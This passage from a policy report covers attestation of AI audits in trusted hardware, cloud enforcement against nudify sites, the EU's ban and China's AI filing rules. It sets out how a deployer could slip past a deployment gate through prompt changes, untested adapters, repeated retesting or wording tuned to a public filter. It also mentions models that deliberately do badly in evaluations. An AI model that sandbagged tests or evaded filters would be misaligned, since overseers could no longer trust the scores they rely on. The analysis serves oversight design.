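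2. As the TEE starts, the hardware measures the software it loads. It hashes each component and adds the result to a running record: new record = hash(old record, hash of the next component). If anyone has changed a component, the final value will be different.
3. The party checking the machine sends a random number. The hardware signs a report containing the final measurement, this number and any data the software wants to add.
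4. The checker compares the report with the values it expects. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three things to confirm: the signature traces back to the manufacturer, the measurement matches one the checker trusts, and the random number is the one it just sent. Without the random number, a dishonest operator could change the software and send an old report.
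5. If everything matches, the checker releases something the software needs, usually a decryption key. A cloud company could instead give the machine permission to connect to the internet.

The fourth step requires a list of trusted measurements, so someone must examine the software beforehand. If its source code is public, anyone can build the same program and calculate the expected measurement. The protocol also depends on trusting the chip vendor and on keeping attackers from physically tampering with the machine.

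### Running the test inside a TEE

The owner of a private model doesn't want to give an auditor the weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions, because the owner could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the owner send the weights and the auditor send the questions to a TEE.

The TEE first creates a pair of encryption keys and puts the public key in its signed report. The owner and the auditor each check the report. The owner then encrypts the weights with the public key, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions, which it has already agreed on with a regulator. Only the software in the TEE can decrypt them, and it runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated space where a malicious model or test program can't interfere with the record.

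When the test ends, the TEE publishes the overall result in a public log, with a signed statement that links the result to hashes of the model and the test. The weights and questions stay secret. When the owner puts the model online in another TEE, the serving program downloads this statement and hashes the weights it received. If that hash doesn't match the model hash in the statement, the program shuts down. If it matches, each user can get a signed record with every answer that links the answer to the tested model.

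Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, a TEE that customers can already rent, and used it to test Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's open-weight model with eight billion parameters. Nitro Enclaves have no access to AI chips, so the model ran on an ordinary processor. The researchers compressed it to about 4 bits per weight to fit it into memory. They used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: XSum (summarising news articles), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and ToxicChat (real user messages, some trying to provoke offensive answers).

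| | Ordinary processor with TEE, compressed model | Ordinary processor without TEE, compressed model | Nvidia L40S chip without TEE, uncompressed model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Similarity to XSum's reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

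The TEE slows the model by only about a tenth, but it roughly doubles the cost because it needs a larger machine. Most of the delay comes from running the model on an ordinary processor instead of an AI chip. The paper's figure of 21.7 times the cost of an AI chip is for that processor outside the TEE. Inside the TEE, the cost is about 48 times the chip's (5.80 ÷ 0.12).

Even so, a test is cheap and would cost far less than an auditor's time. The ToxicChat test limited answers to 256 tokens, so 500 answers contain at most 128,000 tokens. At 1.84 tokens per second, generating them takes about 19 hours and costs around $7. The L40S would take 11 minutes and cost 15 cents.

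This method would be too slow for serving customers, since a 500-token answer would take four and a half minutes. A deployer would need an AI chip with its own TEE, such as Nvidia's H100. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead on such chips to be as low as five times, but had not built this version. When they wrote, the protection didn't extend across several chips, so the model had to fit on one. The tenancy-law firm's seven-billion-parameter model would fit easily, but a trillion-parameter model like Kimi K2.5 takes up about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight, far more than the H100's 80.

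### A deployment gate

Suppose a cloud company will connect a model to the public internet only if the model gave unsafe answers to at most 3% of the prompts in an approved test. The tenancy firm sends its model to an auditor's TEE, where 10 of 500 answers are unsafe. The public log now has an entry with the hashes of the model and the test, and a result of 2%.

The firm rents a machine with a TEE and starts a serving program from the cloud company's approved list. The machine has no public connection yet. The program loads the weights, hashes them and finds the matching entry in the log. It then requests a signed report that includes its own measurement, the model's hash, the log entry and a new public key. The cloud company checks the report and confirms that 2% is below the limit. It then opens the connection and directs users to encrypt their messages with the new key, so only the approved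 program can read them.

With such a gate, the cloud company could identify the running model without reading its weights, and could refuse one model without blocking the rest of the customer's account. A company that rents out ordinary infrastructure can do neither. But the gate would have to cover every machine that can run a model, or the customer could run an untested one on a server without the gate. Customers who use AI chips for weather simulation or film effects would need an exemption, and someone would have to check that they qualified.

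Now the firm changes its system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each user's message. Instead of answering only questions about housing law, the model is now told to help with anything and never refuse. The weights haven't changed, so the hash matches and the gate opens. The log entry is also still true, since the model did give 10 unsafe answers in the auditor's test, but it gave them under the auditor's instructions. In Schnabl and colleagues' ToxicChat test, the model's only instructions were to be a helpful assistant and respond to the message. Nobody has measured how often the model gives unsafe answers under the firm's new instructions.

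The cloud company could include the system prompt in the measurement. Bicakci does this in a design for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. The signed record covers the prompt template, the model and the scoring rules. A grant agency can fix its template for a whole funding round, but the tenancy firm might edit its prompt several times a week, and even correcting a telephone number would close the gate. An auditor could instead test the model under a range of prompts, including hostile ones, and report the worst result.

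Next the firm fine-tunes the model on 200 new questions about eviction. The weights change, so the hash no longer matches and the gate stays closed. The old log entry is still accurate for the old model, but the new one has no test result and has to go back to the auditor, even if the training barely changed it. If the firm retrains every week, it needs 52 tests a year, and each could take longer than the training.

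The firm might also save its fine-tuning as an adapter, a small separate file that modifies the original weights when the model runs. If the serving program hashes only the main file, the modified model will pass the check even though nobody has tested it. The program therefore has to hash everything that affects the model's answers and block anything else from loading later.

A bad model can also pass by luck if it is tested repeatedly. A model that answers unsafely 4% of the time has about a 15% chance of giving 15 or fewer unsafe answers in a test of 500 prompts, which would meet the 3% limit. A firm that made trivial changes and took ten tests with fresh questions would have about an 80% chance of passing at least one. The cloud company would need to see the failed tests too, and the auditor would need a supply of questions that the firm hadn't already trained on.

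### Attesting a filter instead of a model

A gate could avoid most of this retesting by checking a safeguard around the model. Jin, Duan and colleagues built a system that proves a particular filter was running when a service produced an answer (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026).

The TEE first loads and measures an open-source program that contains the filter and controls all input and output. The developer then loads its agent, which can stay private because the measurement doesn't include it. When a user sends a message, the agent's answer must pass through the filter. The hardware then signs a report containing the program's measurement and a hash of the message and answer. The user can compare this measurement with that of the published program to confirm that the filter ran.

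Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and reply to people on messaging services. They tested two safeguards: Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims against the web. To test whether cheating could be detected, they altered the safeguard's code, the signed report and the answer in turn, and verification correctly failed each time.

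Running in the TEE made the filters and the agent 25% to 38% slower. The paper gives an average of 34%, although the four increases in its table average about 30%. Signing a report took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about five milliseconds. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one. A 30-day month would cost about $138 instead of $7.50, which a five-person firm could probably afford. But these prices cover only the agent and the filter program, because the language models ran elsewhere and the agent reached them over the internet.

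The proof would still hold if the tenancy firm rewrote its system prompt or fine-tuned its model, because the measurement includes neither the prompt nor the model. This is useful for a cloud company whose customers change their models all the time. It also means that the cloud company would learn nothing about the model, only that Llama Guard, say, had examined each answer.

Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe material in this experiment, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Since the filter must be public for the proof to work, a dishonest developer can study it and find wording that gets past it. The agent might also exploit a flaw in the surrounding program to skip the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only text that can't run as code, and they warn against advertising the proof as proof of safety.

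### Linking a fine-tuned model to its parent

The tenancy firm could also try to show exactly how it had changed an approved model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets a customer check whether a cloud company fine-tuned a model as agreed. The customer supplies the training data and settings but can't see the weights, and wants to know that the cloud company used the right model and did all the work.

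Repeating the whole training run in a TEE would need too much memory, so AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few training steps. While training runs at full speed on ordinary chips, the cloud company saves the model's state at the start and end of each block and sends the customer hashes of these states. Afterwards, the customer picks some blocks, and a TEE recalculates them from the saved states. The record is probably genuine if the results match within the hardware's normal small rounding differences, each block starts where the last one ended, and the first block starts from a state that matches the published hash of the original model.

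The strength of the check depends on how many blocks the customer samples. If a share *p* of the blocks is false and the customer checks *n* at random,

chance of catching at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of the blocks are false, checking 300 blocks finds at least one false one about 95% of the time. If only one block in 10,000 is false, 300 checks find a false one only 3% of the time. The customer must choose which blocks to check after training ends, because otherwise the cloud company could be honest only in the blocks it expected to be checked.

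This system could also work in reverse, with the firm proving to its cloud company that its model came from a named parent through a named set of training data. This would be much stronger evidence than the statistical lineage tests in the previous section, but it would need the firm's cooperation during training, so it can't help with models that already exist. An exact record of fine-tuning also doesn't show that the resulting model is safe, because the firm could truthfully record that it had trained the model on 3,000 examples of answering dangerous requests.

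Some methods, such as zero-knowledge proofs, need no special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that someone carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret data in it. These proofs are still too slow for large models. According to the AFTUNE paper, one such system adds as much as 15 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters.

### A true record can describe a bad test

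Bicakci points out that attestation can show that the approved model processed the right input in the right environment and that nobody changed the output afterwards, but not that the output was any good. The same limit applies to all of these systems. A signed test result proves that a certain model got a certain score on a certain test, but whether that score is a reason to let the model onto the internet depends on the test.

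ToxicChat, for example, has little to do with the most likely harm from a housing-law assistant. The firm's model could get a perfect score and still cause tenants to lose their homes by politely giving them the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction.

Even as a measure of toxicity, a test with 500 prompts is imprecise. A toxicity rate of 2.4% means 12 toxic answers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3% to 4.2%. The compressed model did better than the uncompressed one by a single answer. Only 1.78% of ToxicChat's messages, or about nine in 500, are attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, so the test provides very little evidence of how the model copes with a determined attacker.

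A model may also behave differently during testing. Schnabl and colleagues mention research on models that deliberately do badly in evaluations, which could hide a dangerous ability. The TEE would still sign the misleading score.

Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, but also harder for outsiders to judge the test, because the public log shows only a hash. An auditor who wanted repeat business could write 500 easy questions, and the certificate would look just as valid as one for a demanding test. Schnabl and colleagues rely on the regulator to approve the questions beforehand. If a cloud company acted without a law, some other independent body would have to approve them.

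### What cloud companies could offer now

How soon a cloud company could run such a gate depends partly on what it already sells. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates twenty ways of governing AI models in use, based mainly on documents that AWS, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had published by May 2026. Working commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, and most of the other five involve proof.

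| What a company could offer | Ansari's rating | Products in May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer identity checks and request logs | Available now | All four companies |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Available now | All four, each built differently |
| Unsigned reports of test results | Available now | AWS, Google and OpenAI, though OpenAI planned to close its service in November |
| Attestation that a model ran in a TEE | 2 to 3 years | AWS and Google rent out TEEs but don't offer this for the models they host |
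| A signed certificate for each answer | 5 to 10 years | None |
| Signed test results | Needs research | None |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 5 to 10 years | None |

Ansari argues that offering TEE attestation depends on a business decision rather than new technology, and that making it available would do more than any other single step. The rating may be too cautious, because he left out Microsoft Azure as too similar to OpenAI. Bicakci describes an Azure service that already runs a language model in a TEE, with a public policy specifying the approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt. Signed test results may also be closer to practical use than the table suggests, at least for small models, since Schnabl and colleagues produced them in 2025 on hardware that AWS rents to anyone.

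These ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed on five, and differed by one step on the other two. Ansari confirmed the companies' claims by searching their documents for key terms rather than reading them in full.

For small deployers, the most useful part of Ansari's analysis is the distinction between safeguards trained into a model and those that run outside it. Anyone who controls the weights can remove the first kind by fine-tuning. A separate filter, request limit or account suspension continues to work unless the same person also controls the platform. This favors managed model services, where the cloud company runs the outer safeguards itself. On a rented machine, the tenancy firm controls both the weights and the platform, so the cloud company would need attestation to know whether a filter was running.

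Cloud platforms are the strongest enforcers in the study. They can use ten of the twenty mechanisms as their main tools, while a national regulator can use seven. However, Ansari notes that none of this reaches open-weight models that people run on their own hardware. He also finds nothing adequate against a state that runs its own data centers, though a housing-law assistant is unlikely to raise that problem.

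### Who would sign for a small deployer

A signed test result is of little use to a cloud company unless it trusts whoever designed the test. Ansari thinks the industry can't provide that trust by itself if the companies under scrutiny also set the standards, because an independent body needs to check the attestation. Governments have begun to consider who might audit AI companies, mostly the largest developers.

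On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check the monitoring again, and report to an independent committee of its board. The Accord is voluntary, though it mentions that turning these steps into law over time may make sense.

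The Accord calls on every company that trains and deploys frontier models to take these steps, which leaves out the tenancy firm. A five-person company would also struggle to form an independent board committee. The auditor would examine a company's controls rather than sign a result for a specific set of weights, so a cloud company would have nothing to compare with the hash in an attestation report.

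None of the four layers makes cloud companies responsible for checking their customers. Google and Nvidia signed, but Amazon and Microsoft, which own the other two best-known hyperscalers, did not. Arnold & Porter expects that the commitments could still spread to companies that didn't sign, including the signatories' customers, through contracts, purchasing terms and insurance. For instance, a signatory could require outside audits from businesses that build on its models. Such a requirement would affect a deployer that rents a closed model from OpenAI sooner than one that downloads open weights and has no continuing contract with the developer.

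Two Californian bills deal more directly with who may act as an auditor. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits. Certification would have been voluntary, but a small firm that could pay for it might have sought it for the legal protection. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. Neither bill, as first written, appears to have given cloud companies a role. A register would still help a cloud company decide whose signatures to accept, since the company could at least exclude unregistered auditors.

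The tenancy firm's cheapest option would be to run a tested release unchanged and rely on a result the original developer had paid for. An auditor could write one test for fine-tuned housing-law assistants and let dozens of firms run it in a TEE for a few dollars each in computing, which would spread the cost of writing good questions. The auditor would still want to be paid for the risk of being sued if a model that passed gave a tenant bad advice.

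The cloud company could also write the test and sign the results itself. It has the machines and the customers, and it wouldn't need to wait for a legislature. But it would have a conflict of interest because it offers its own managed models.

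## How cloud companies enforce their own terms: the case of "nudify" services

Cloud companies need no new technology to turn away a customer who openly breaks their rules. Nudify services are a good test of how often they do it. A visitor to one of these websites uploads a photograph of a real person, usually a woman, and an AI model returns a fake nude image of her. Most of these sites advertise what they do, so cloud companies can identify them without inspecting the model. Publishing such images is a federal crime in the US, and the big infrastructure companies forbid illegal use of their services (Cole, 2026, *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*).

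### Who keeps the sites online

In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published a study of 85 nudify sites. The investigators, led by Santiago Lakatos, reviewed every site by hand and inspected its source code. Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. (A content delivery company such as Cloudflare keeps copies of a site's pages on servers around the world and shields the site from attacks.) Visitors could log in to 53 of the sites with a Google account. Wired, which also reported the findings, put the sites' combined traffic at about 18.5 million visitors a month and their income at up to $36 million a year.

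That income is tiny next to the sales of AWS, which exceeded $100 billion in 2024, so losing the sites would barely have affected Amazon's revenue even if they had spent every dollar on its servers. A better explanation for their presence than revenue is that checking for such customers costs money and nobody required the companies to do it.

Later studies found mostly the same companies. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) searched for sites in March 2026 and examined their domain records and security certificates. Cole reports on a paper by Hany Farid, Sophie Nightingale and Sarah Morgan, who studied sites that host fake nudes rather than make them.

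| Study | Sites | Traffic | Companies behind them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lakatos, July 2025 | 85 nudify sites | About 18.5 million visitors a month | Amazon or Cloudflare on 62, Google login on 53 |
| Indicator (2025), December | 10 of the most visited nudify sites | Over 10 million visits in October | Cloudflare on 5, Google login on 6 |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026 | 181 nudify sites | 40.1 million unique visitors a month | Cloudflare on 104, Vercel on 28 |
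| Farid and colleagues, as reported by Cole, 2026 | 88 sites hosting fake nudes | Not reported | Mostly Cloudflare, also Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Proton |

The traffic figures don't show that demand doubled between 2025 and 2026, because the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more sites and included face-swap and photo-editing tools that lacked safeguards. The institute also stresses that nothing suggests the infrastructure companies knew what these customers were doing.

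Source code and domain records show which company delivers a site's pages, but not whose AI chips make the images. A site behind Cloudflare could send each photograph to a rented server anywhere. The studies are therefore better evidence about how infrastructure companies treat openly abusive customers than about compute rental.

Malwarebytes' *“Nudify” deepfakes stored unprotected online* (2025) reports that a researcher found 93,485 images and data files from GenNomis, a South Korean nudify service, in AWS storage that had no password protection. If the service had set a password, the researcher could not have viewed the files and, by AWS's account, neither could its own staff.

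### What the companies did about it

After the July 2025 investigation, Google stopped providing its login to 23 of the sites, according to Indicator. Amazon told Wired that it reviews reports of violations and disables prohibited content. The association of US state attorneys general cited the investigation in a letter urging payment companies to act.

These steps had little visible effect on the largest sites. In its December follow-up, Indicator found that ten of the most visited had 4% more traffic in October 2025 than six months earlier. Clothoff, one of the best known, received 1.98 million visits in October, more than twice its earlier monthly average. Six of the ten offered a Google login.

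When Cole asked Google about the September 2026 paper, a spokesperson said the company couldn't investigate without the specific domains. That is reasonable, but Google could use the same keyword searches, Google Alerts and free web-analysis tools that Farid and colleagues used to find the sites in six weeks. Google and its competitors mostly wait for someone to send them a list of domains.

A company that receives a complaint may also say it is the wrong one to contact. Cloudflare says in its transparency report for the second half of 2025 that it can't remove material that others host, so it generally forwards removal requests to the hosting company. WordPress told Cole that it is open-source software and hosts nothing. Farid replied that WordPress.com, a related business, does host websites. Both companies have a point about their technical role, but Cloudflare could still stop protecting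 a site it can't delete, and many sites would struggle without that protection.

Blocking one web address achieves little if the operator has others. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue closely examined 28 sites and found among them at least 12 groups of domains that appeared to share an operator, because they used the same icon file. Some shared an internet address or a support email. The operators use standard tools that let them quickly put a copy of a site online after a takedown. The institute concludes that a few companies could disrupt much of the industry, but they would need to coordinate and sustain the effort.

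An identity check would help because registration records do not show who owns 80% of the 181 domains. With one, a cloud company could close all of an operator's accounts at once. A provenance check would help much less, since operators typically build these services on general open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, and many could pass by truthfully naming a well-known original release. A safety test would be more useful, because an auditor could upload photographs of consenting adults and see whether the service undresses them.

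### The EU ban

From 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act bans "nudify" services themselves. The ban covers anyone who places on the market, puts into service or uses an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

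Most of the burden falls on what the Act calls the provider, meaning the company that offers an AI system under its own name. A small firm that rents chips and sells a nudify service is a provider in this sense. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) sets out two ways in which a provider can break the law. One is to offer a system whose intended purpose is to make such images. The other applies to general tools, and requires both of these conditions:

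- The system's design makes such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this and correct misuse that people observe or report.

Suppose a five-person firm sells an editor that lets clothes shops show the same model in different outfits. A user discovers that asking for "no outfit" reliably produces a nude. The firm never intended this, but it would probably break the law if it had no filter. Forbidding such use in its terms would hardly be enough, because the law's recitals list usage restrictions as only one measure, alongside refusal training, output filters and abuse detection.

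The ban applies to deployers, the Act's term for those who use a system, only if they use it to make the forbidden material. People acting for purely personal reasons have no duties as deployers, according to the amended text published by Osborne Clarke (2026). The ban therefore seems not to cover a teenager who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph, which leaves the case to criminal law. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't extend to banned ones, so the ban still applies if a system is given away.

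A company that only rents out machines is neither a provider nor a deployer, so the ban doesn't require it to check what its customers run. A cloud company that offered its own image model through a managed service would be a provider and would need safeguards. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, may put some pressure on companies that only rent out machines, because hosts can lose their protection from liability if they learn of illegal content and leave it up. A notice about a nudify site might be enough to establish that knowledge, but this still gives hosts a reason to act on complaints rather than to look for illegal content themselves.

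On the first day of the ban, the European Commission sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). These are platforms through which people find "nudify" services, and none is a cloud hosting service. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comments until 8 January 2027.

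### What the three largest clouds ask of AI customers

The three largest cloud companies prohibit many uses of their services but require little proof of compliance. Customers who rent machines are bound only by a general acceptable use policy, which they accept when opening an account, and they normally don't have to show that they comply with it.

The rules for managed AI services are more specific. In 2025, AWS's Responsible AI Policy forbade customers to use its AI services for non-consensual sexual imagery, and Google and Microsoft had similar bans. Microsoft also made customers apply for access to some sensitive features, including facial recognition and custom synthetic voices, and for permission to weaken the standard content filters on OpenAI's models. Applicants described their intended use, and Microsoft decided whether to allow it.

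Microsoft's application process is the closest of these to a provenance and safety attestation requirement, since customers must supply information before getting access. But that information is about how they intend to use Microsoft's own service. None of these rules required customers to show where their own models came from or to produce a signed safety test.

Cloud companies examine some of the models they offer to customers. Microsoft said in 2025 that it scanned the most prominent models in its catalogue for malware and hidden backdoors. This protects customers from a bad release, but it doesn't cover what a customer later does to the model. AWS let customers import their own fine-tuned weights into Bedrock. Imported models would be an easy place to start checking provenance, because AWS receives the files and could compare them with a signed release without inspecting a rented machine.

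### Customers that lost their service

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli military but left the customer's other services in place. The Guardian and two partner publications had reported the month before that the unit used Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a large scale. Microsoft said its review relied on its own business records, without reading the customer's content. Those records were enough to support a decision once journalists had told Microsoft what to look for.

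Cloudflare's best-known case also began outside the company. In 2022 Clara Sorrenti, a transgender streamer, started a campaign for Cloudflare to drop Kiwi Farms, a site whose users harassed and stalked people. Cloudflare first refused, then dropped the site, citing an immediate threat to human life. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, called this "an extraordinary decision" and, given Cloudflare's role, a dangerous one, according to The Star's *Citing imminent danger Cloudflare drops hate site Kiwi Farms* (2022).

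Kiwi Farms moved to a Russian web address and a Russian company, DDoS-Guard. Fortune (2022) reported that the site's owner had registered the address in July, which suggests that he had prepared to lose Cloudflare's service. DDoS-Guard soon dropped the site too. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, the owner then moved between several hosting arrangements and began building his own defences against attacks. He could do this without Cloudflare's permission, though it took time and technical skill.

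MrDeepFakes, a large site for sharing deepfake pornography, closed in 2025 after a critical service provider withdrew and didn't recover, according to CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down after service provider pulls support*. The site's farewell notice also cited data loss. This may have mattered more, because an archive of videos and forum posts is hard to rebuild, whereas a nudify service can restart with a copy of its model, some code and a new server.

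### Where private enforcement is faster

Once a cloud company decides to act, it can move much faster than a legislature. The EU's law entered into force in July 2026 and its ban on nudify services began to apply that December, more than three years after girls in several countries started finding that classmates had made fake nudes of them. Amazon took Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump, offline within days of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and Parler stayed offline for about a month.

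A cloud company's decision can also apply in every country at once, which a regulator's action may not. Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* describes how a warning from Australia's online safety regulator led a British company to withdraw three popular nudify services from Australia. People elsewhere could presumably still use them. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, fined the company behind another service £50,000 for failing to check users' ages, and the company had already blocked British visitors.

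Regulators may also have trouble finding someone to fine. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports that one of the busiest nudify sites has company registrations in Belize and England, including one at a home in Norwich, while its terms say that Estonian law applies. A court might need months to work out who is responsible, but the company hosting the site can close the account without settling that question. Payment companies have put similar pressure on an AI image site.

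This makes private enforcement most attractive when the violation is obvious and the harm is serious. It is less attractive for a documentation rule, because a wrongly accused firm could lose its service worldwide within hours, before anyone had checked whether its model lacked a safety test.

### The reward for not joining

Each of the large cloud companies could immediately add a provenance or safety requirement to its contracts. In the US, a company acting alone has broad freedom to choose its customers, provided that it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly (*United States v. Colgate*, 1919). When Parler sued Amazon, a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore Parler's service.

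The commercial incentives are less favorable. Suppose there are only two cloud companies, A and B, each with 1,000 small AI customers. The following numbers are illustrative:

- Each customer brings in $1,000 of profit a year.
- Checking costs $100 a year for every customer that the company keeps.
- At each company, 300 customers can't pass the check. If the other company doesn't check, they move there.
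- As long as either company skips the check, scandals and stricter regulation cost each of them $500,000 a year.

If both check, each keeps 700 customers and earns 700 × $900 = $630,000. If neither does, each earns $1,000,000 − $500,000 = $500,000. If only A checks, A earns $630,000 − $500,000 = $130,000, while B serves 1,300 customers and earns $1,300,000 − $500,000 = $800,000.

| Yearly profit | B checks | B doesn't check |
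| --- | --- | --- |
| A checks | A $630,000, B $630,000 | A $130,000, B $800,000 |
| A doesn't check | A $800,000, B $130,000 | A $500,000, B $500,000 |

Both companies would be better off if both checked. But each earns more by not checking, whatever the other does, so a promise to check would be hard to keep unless someone could punish the company that broke it. In this example, a yearly penalty of more than $370,000 for not checking would make checking the better choice whatever the other company did. A law could impose such a penalty, and so could a supplier such as Nvidia by withholding chips.

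The example leaves out the cost of moving to another company, which would keep some customers in place, and customers who might prefer a cloud with a cleaner reputation. But there are many more than two companies, and a customer needs only one that doesn't check. Some hosts attract customers by not checking. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes companies that rent servers to criminals and offer permissive rules, slow responses to complaints and a convenient jurisdiction.

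### Competition law and conflicts of interest

The two companies could try to solve the problem with an agreement, but they would have less freedom than when acting alone. US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are suspicious of competitors that jointly refuse to serve someone.

A small deployer that was denied compute for lacking a safety attestation could make almost the same complaint as the maker of a gas burner did in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). An industry association had refused the burner a seal of approval, and gas utilities belonging to the association then refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The maker said that the tests weren't objective and that its competitors influenced them. Lower courts dismissed the complaint, but the Supreme Court allowed it to go forward.

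The law has become more flexible since then. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that not every joint exclusion is automatically illegal. The risk is higher if the companies have market power or control something that a competitor needs. The three largest cloud providers held well over half of the world cloud infrastructure market in 2025, so they would have reason to be careful. EU law also restricts such agreements, but can exempt one if its benefits outweigh the harm, consumers share in the benefits, and the restriction is necessary.

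The companies could reduce the risk by letting an independent body write the test, opening it to every deployer on equal terms and each deciding for itself whether to require it. An agreement to refuse only nudify services, which the EU has banned, would also be easier to defend. Refusing every undocumented model would exclude many lawful ones, including some that compete with the cloud companies' own products.

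The cloud companies have invested heavily in those products. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025, and Google develops Gemini and also owns part of Anthropic. If AWS told the tenancy firm that its open-weight model lacked the right documents, the firm's easiest replacement might be Claude on Bedrock. Amazon would then earn money both from selling the service and from its investment in Anthropic.

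This conflict hasn't obviously shaped the rules so far. AWS has invested in the company that makes Claude, yet on Bedrock it monitors the newest Claude models more closely than open-weight ones. The clouds have also been slow to remove nudify services, though removing them would bring the clouds' own models few new customers. A documentation requirement would be different, because many of the firms it excluded would be looking for a new model. A firm that suspected AWS of enforcing the requirement to sell its own models would have trouble proving it, since AWS doesn't need a particular reason to end the firm's contract.

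## China's registration numbers for AI services

In China, a company must report a generative AI service to the government before offering it to the public, and must then display an official number in the product. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs this system under interim measures that took effect in August 2023. It is the closest any system comes to a provenance check on small deployers, because even a firm that only builds on someone else's model must tell the government which model it uses. Because the government imposes this requirement on everyone, no company loses customers by being the only one to ask for the information.

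### Filing a model and registering an app

A developer that offers its own model to the public has to file an application through the CAC's local office, and the national CAC makes the final decision. According to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a lawyers' guide for companies, the developer usually has to explain the model's origin, training data and capabilities, and how the company filters content and controls risks.

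A firm that only calls a filed model needs a lighter registration from the local office. The registration covers who runs the service, which model it calls, what the service does and how the firm will meet its own safety duties. The Cyberspace Administration of China repeats in its latest notice on filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), that services already online must show the model's name and its filing number, or the service's own launch number, in a prominent place or on the product page.

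Under a rule like this, Cursor's customers might still not have learned that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. Cursor had retrained the model so heavily that it would probably have needed its own filing, under the new name. The regulator would have learned where the model came from, but the public would have seen only the name Composer 2.

China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the safety assessment in a technical document in February 2024, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks. The developer, or a firm it hires, tests the model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a collection that covers all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Many of the questions are meant to provoke bad answers. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of a sample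 it should answer.

Suppose the tenancy firm wants to advise tenants in Shanghai. If it calls a filed Chinese model and adds its own instructions and a library of housing cases, it should only need to register. If it runs an open-weight model that has no filing on a rented server under its own name, it normally has to file as a developer. A firm that uses a model only for its own employees generally doesn't have to register or file.

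Fine-tuning is harder to classify. No public rule sets how much fine-tuning turns someone else's filed model into a new one. Mondaq's guide tells companies to consider whether the model's weights changed, whether its abilities changed substantially, who controls it and who is responsible for its answers. The tenancy firm changed the weights and controls the result, so it would probably have to file.

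Beijing officials said in February 2026 that guiding applicants individually had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Two months is still a long wait for a five-person firm with one product, which gives it a good reason to call a large company's filed model instead of adapting its own.

The register doesn't seem to track individual versions of a model. In September and October 2026 the CAC recorded 133 new filings but a change to only one existing filing, though developers must have updated many more of the 1,112 services already listed.

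### How app stores enforce the rules

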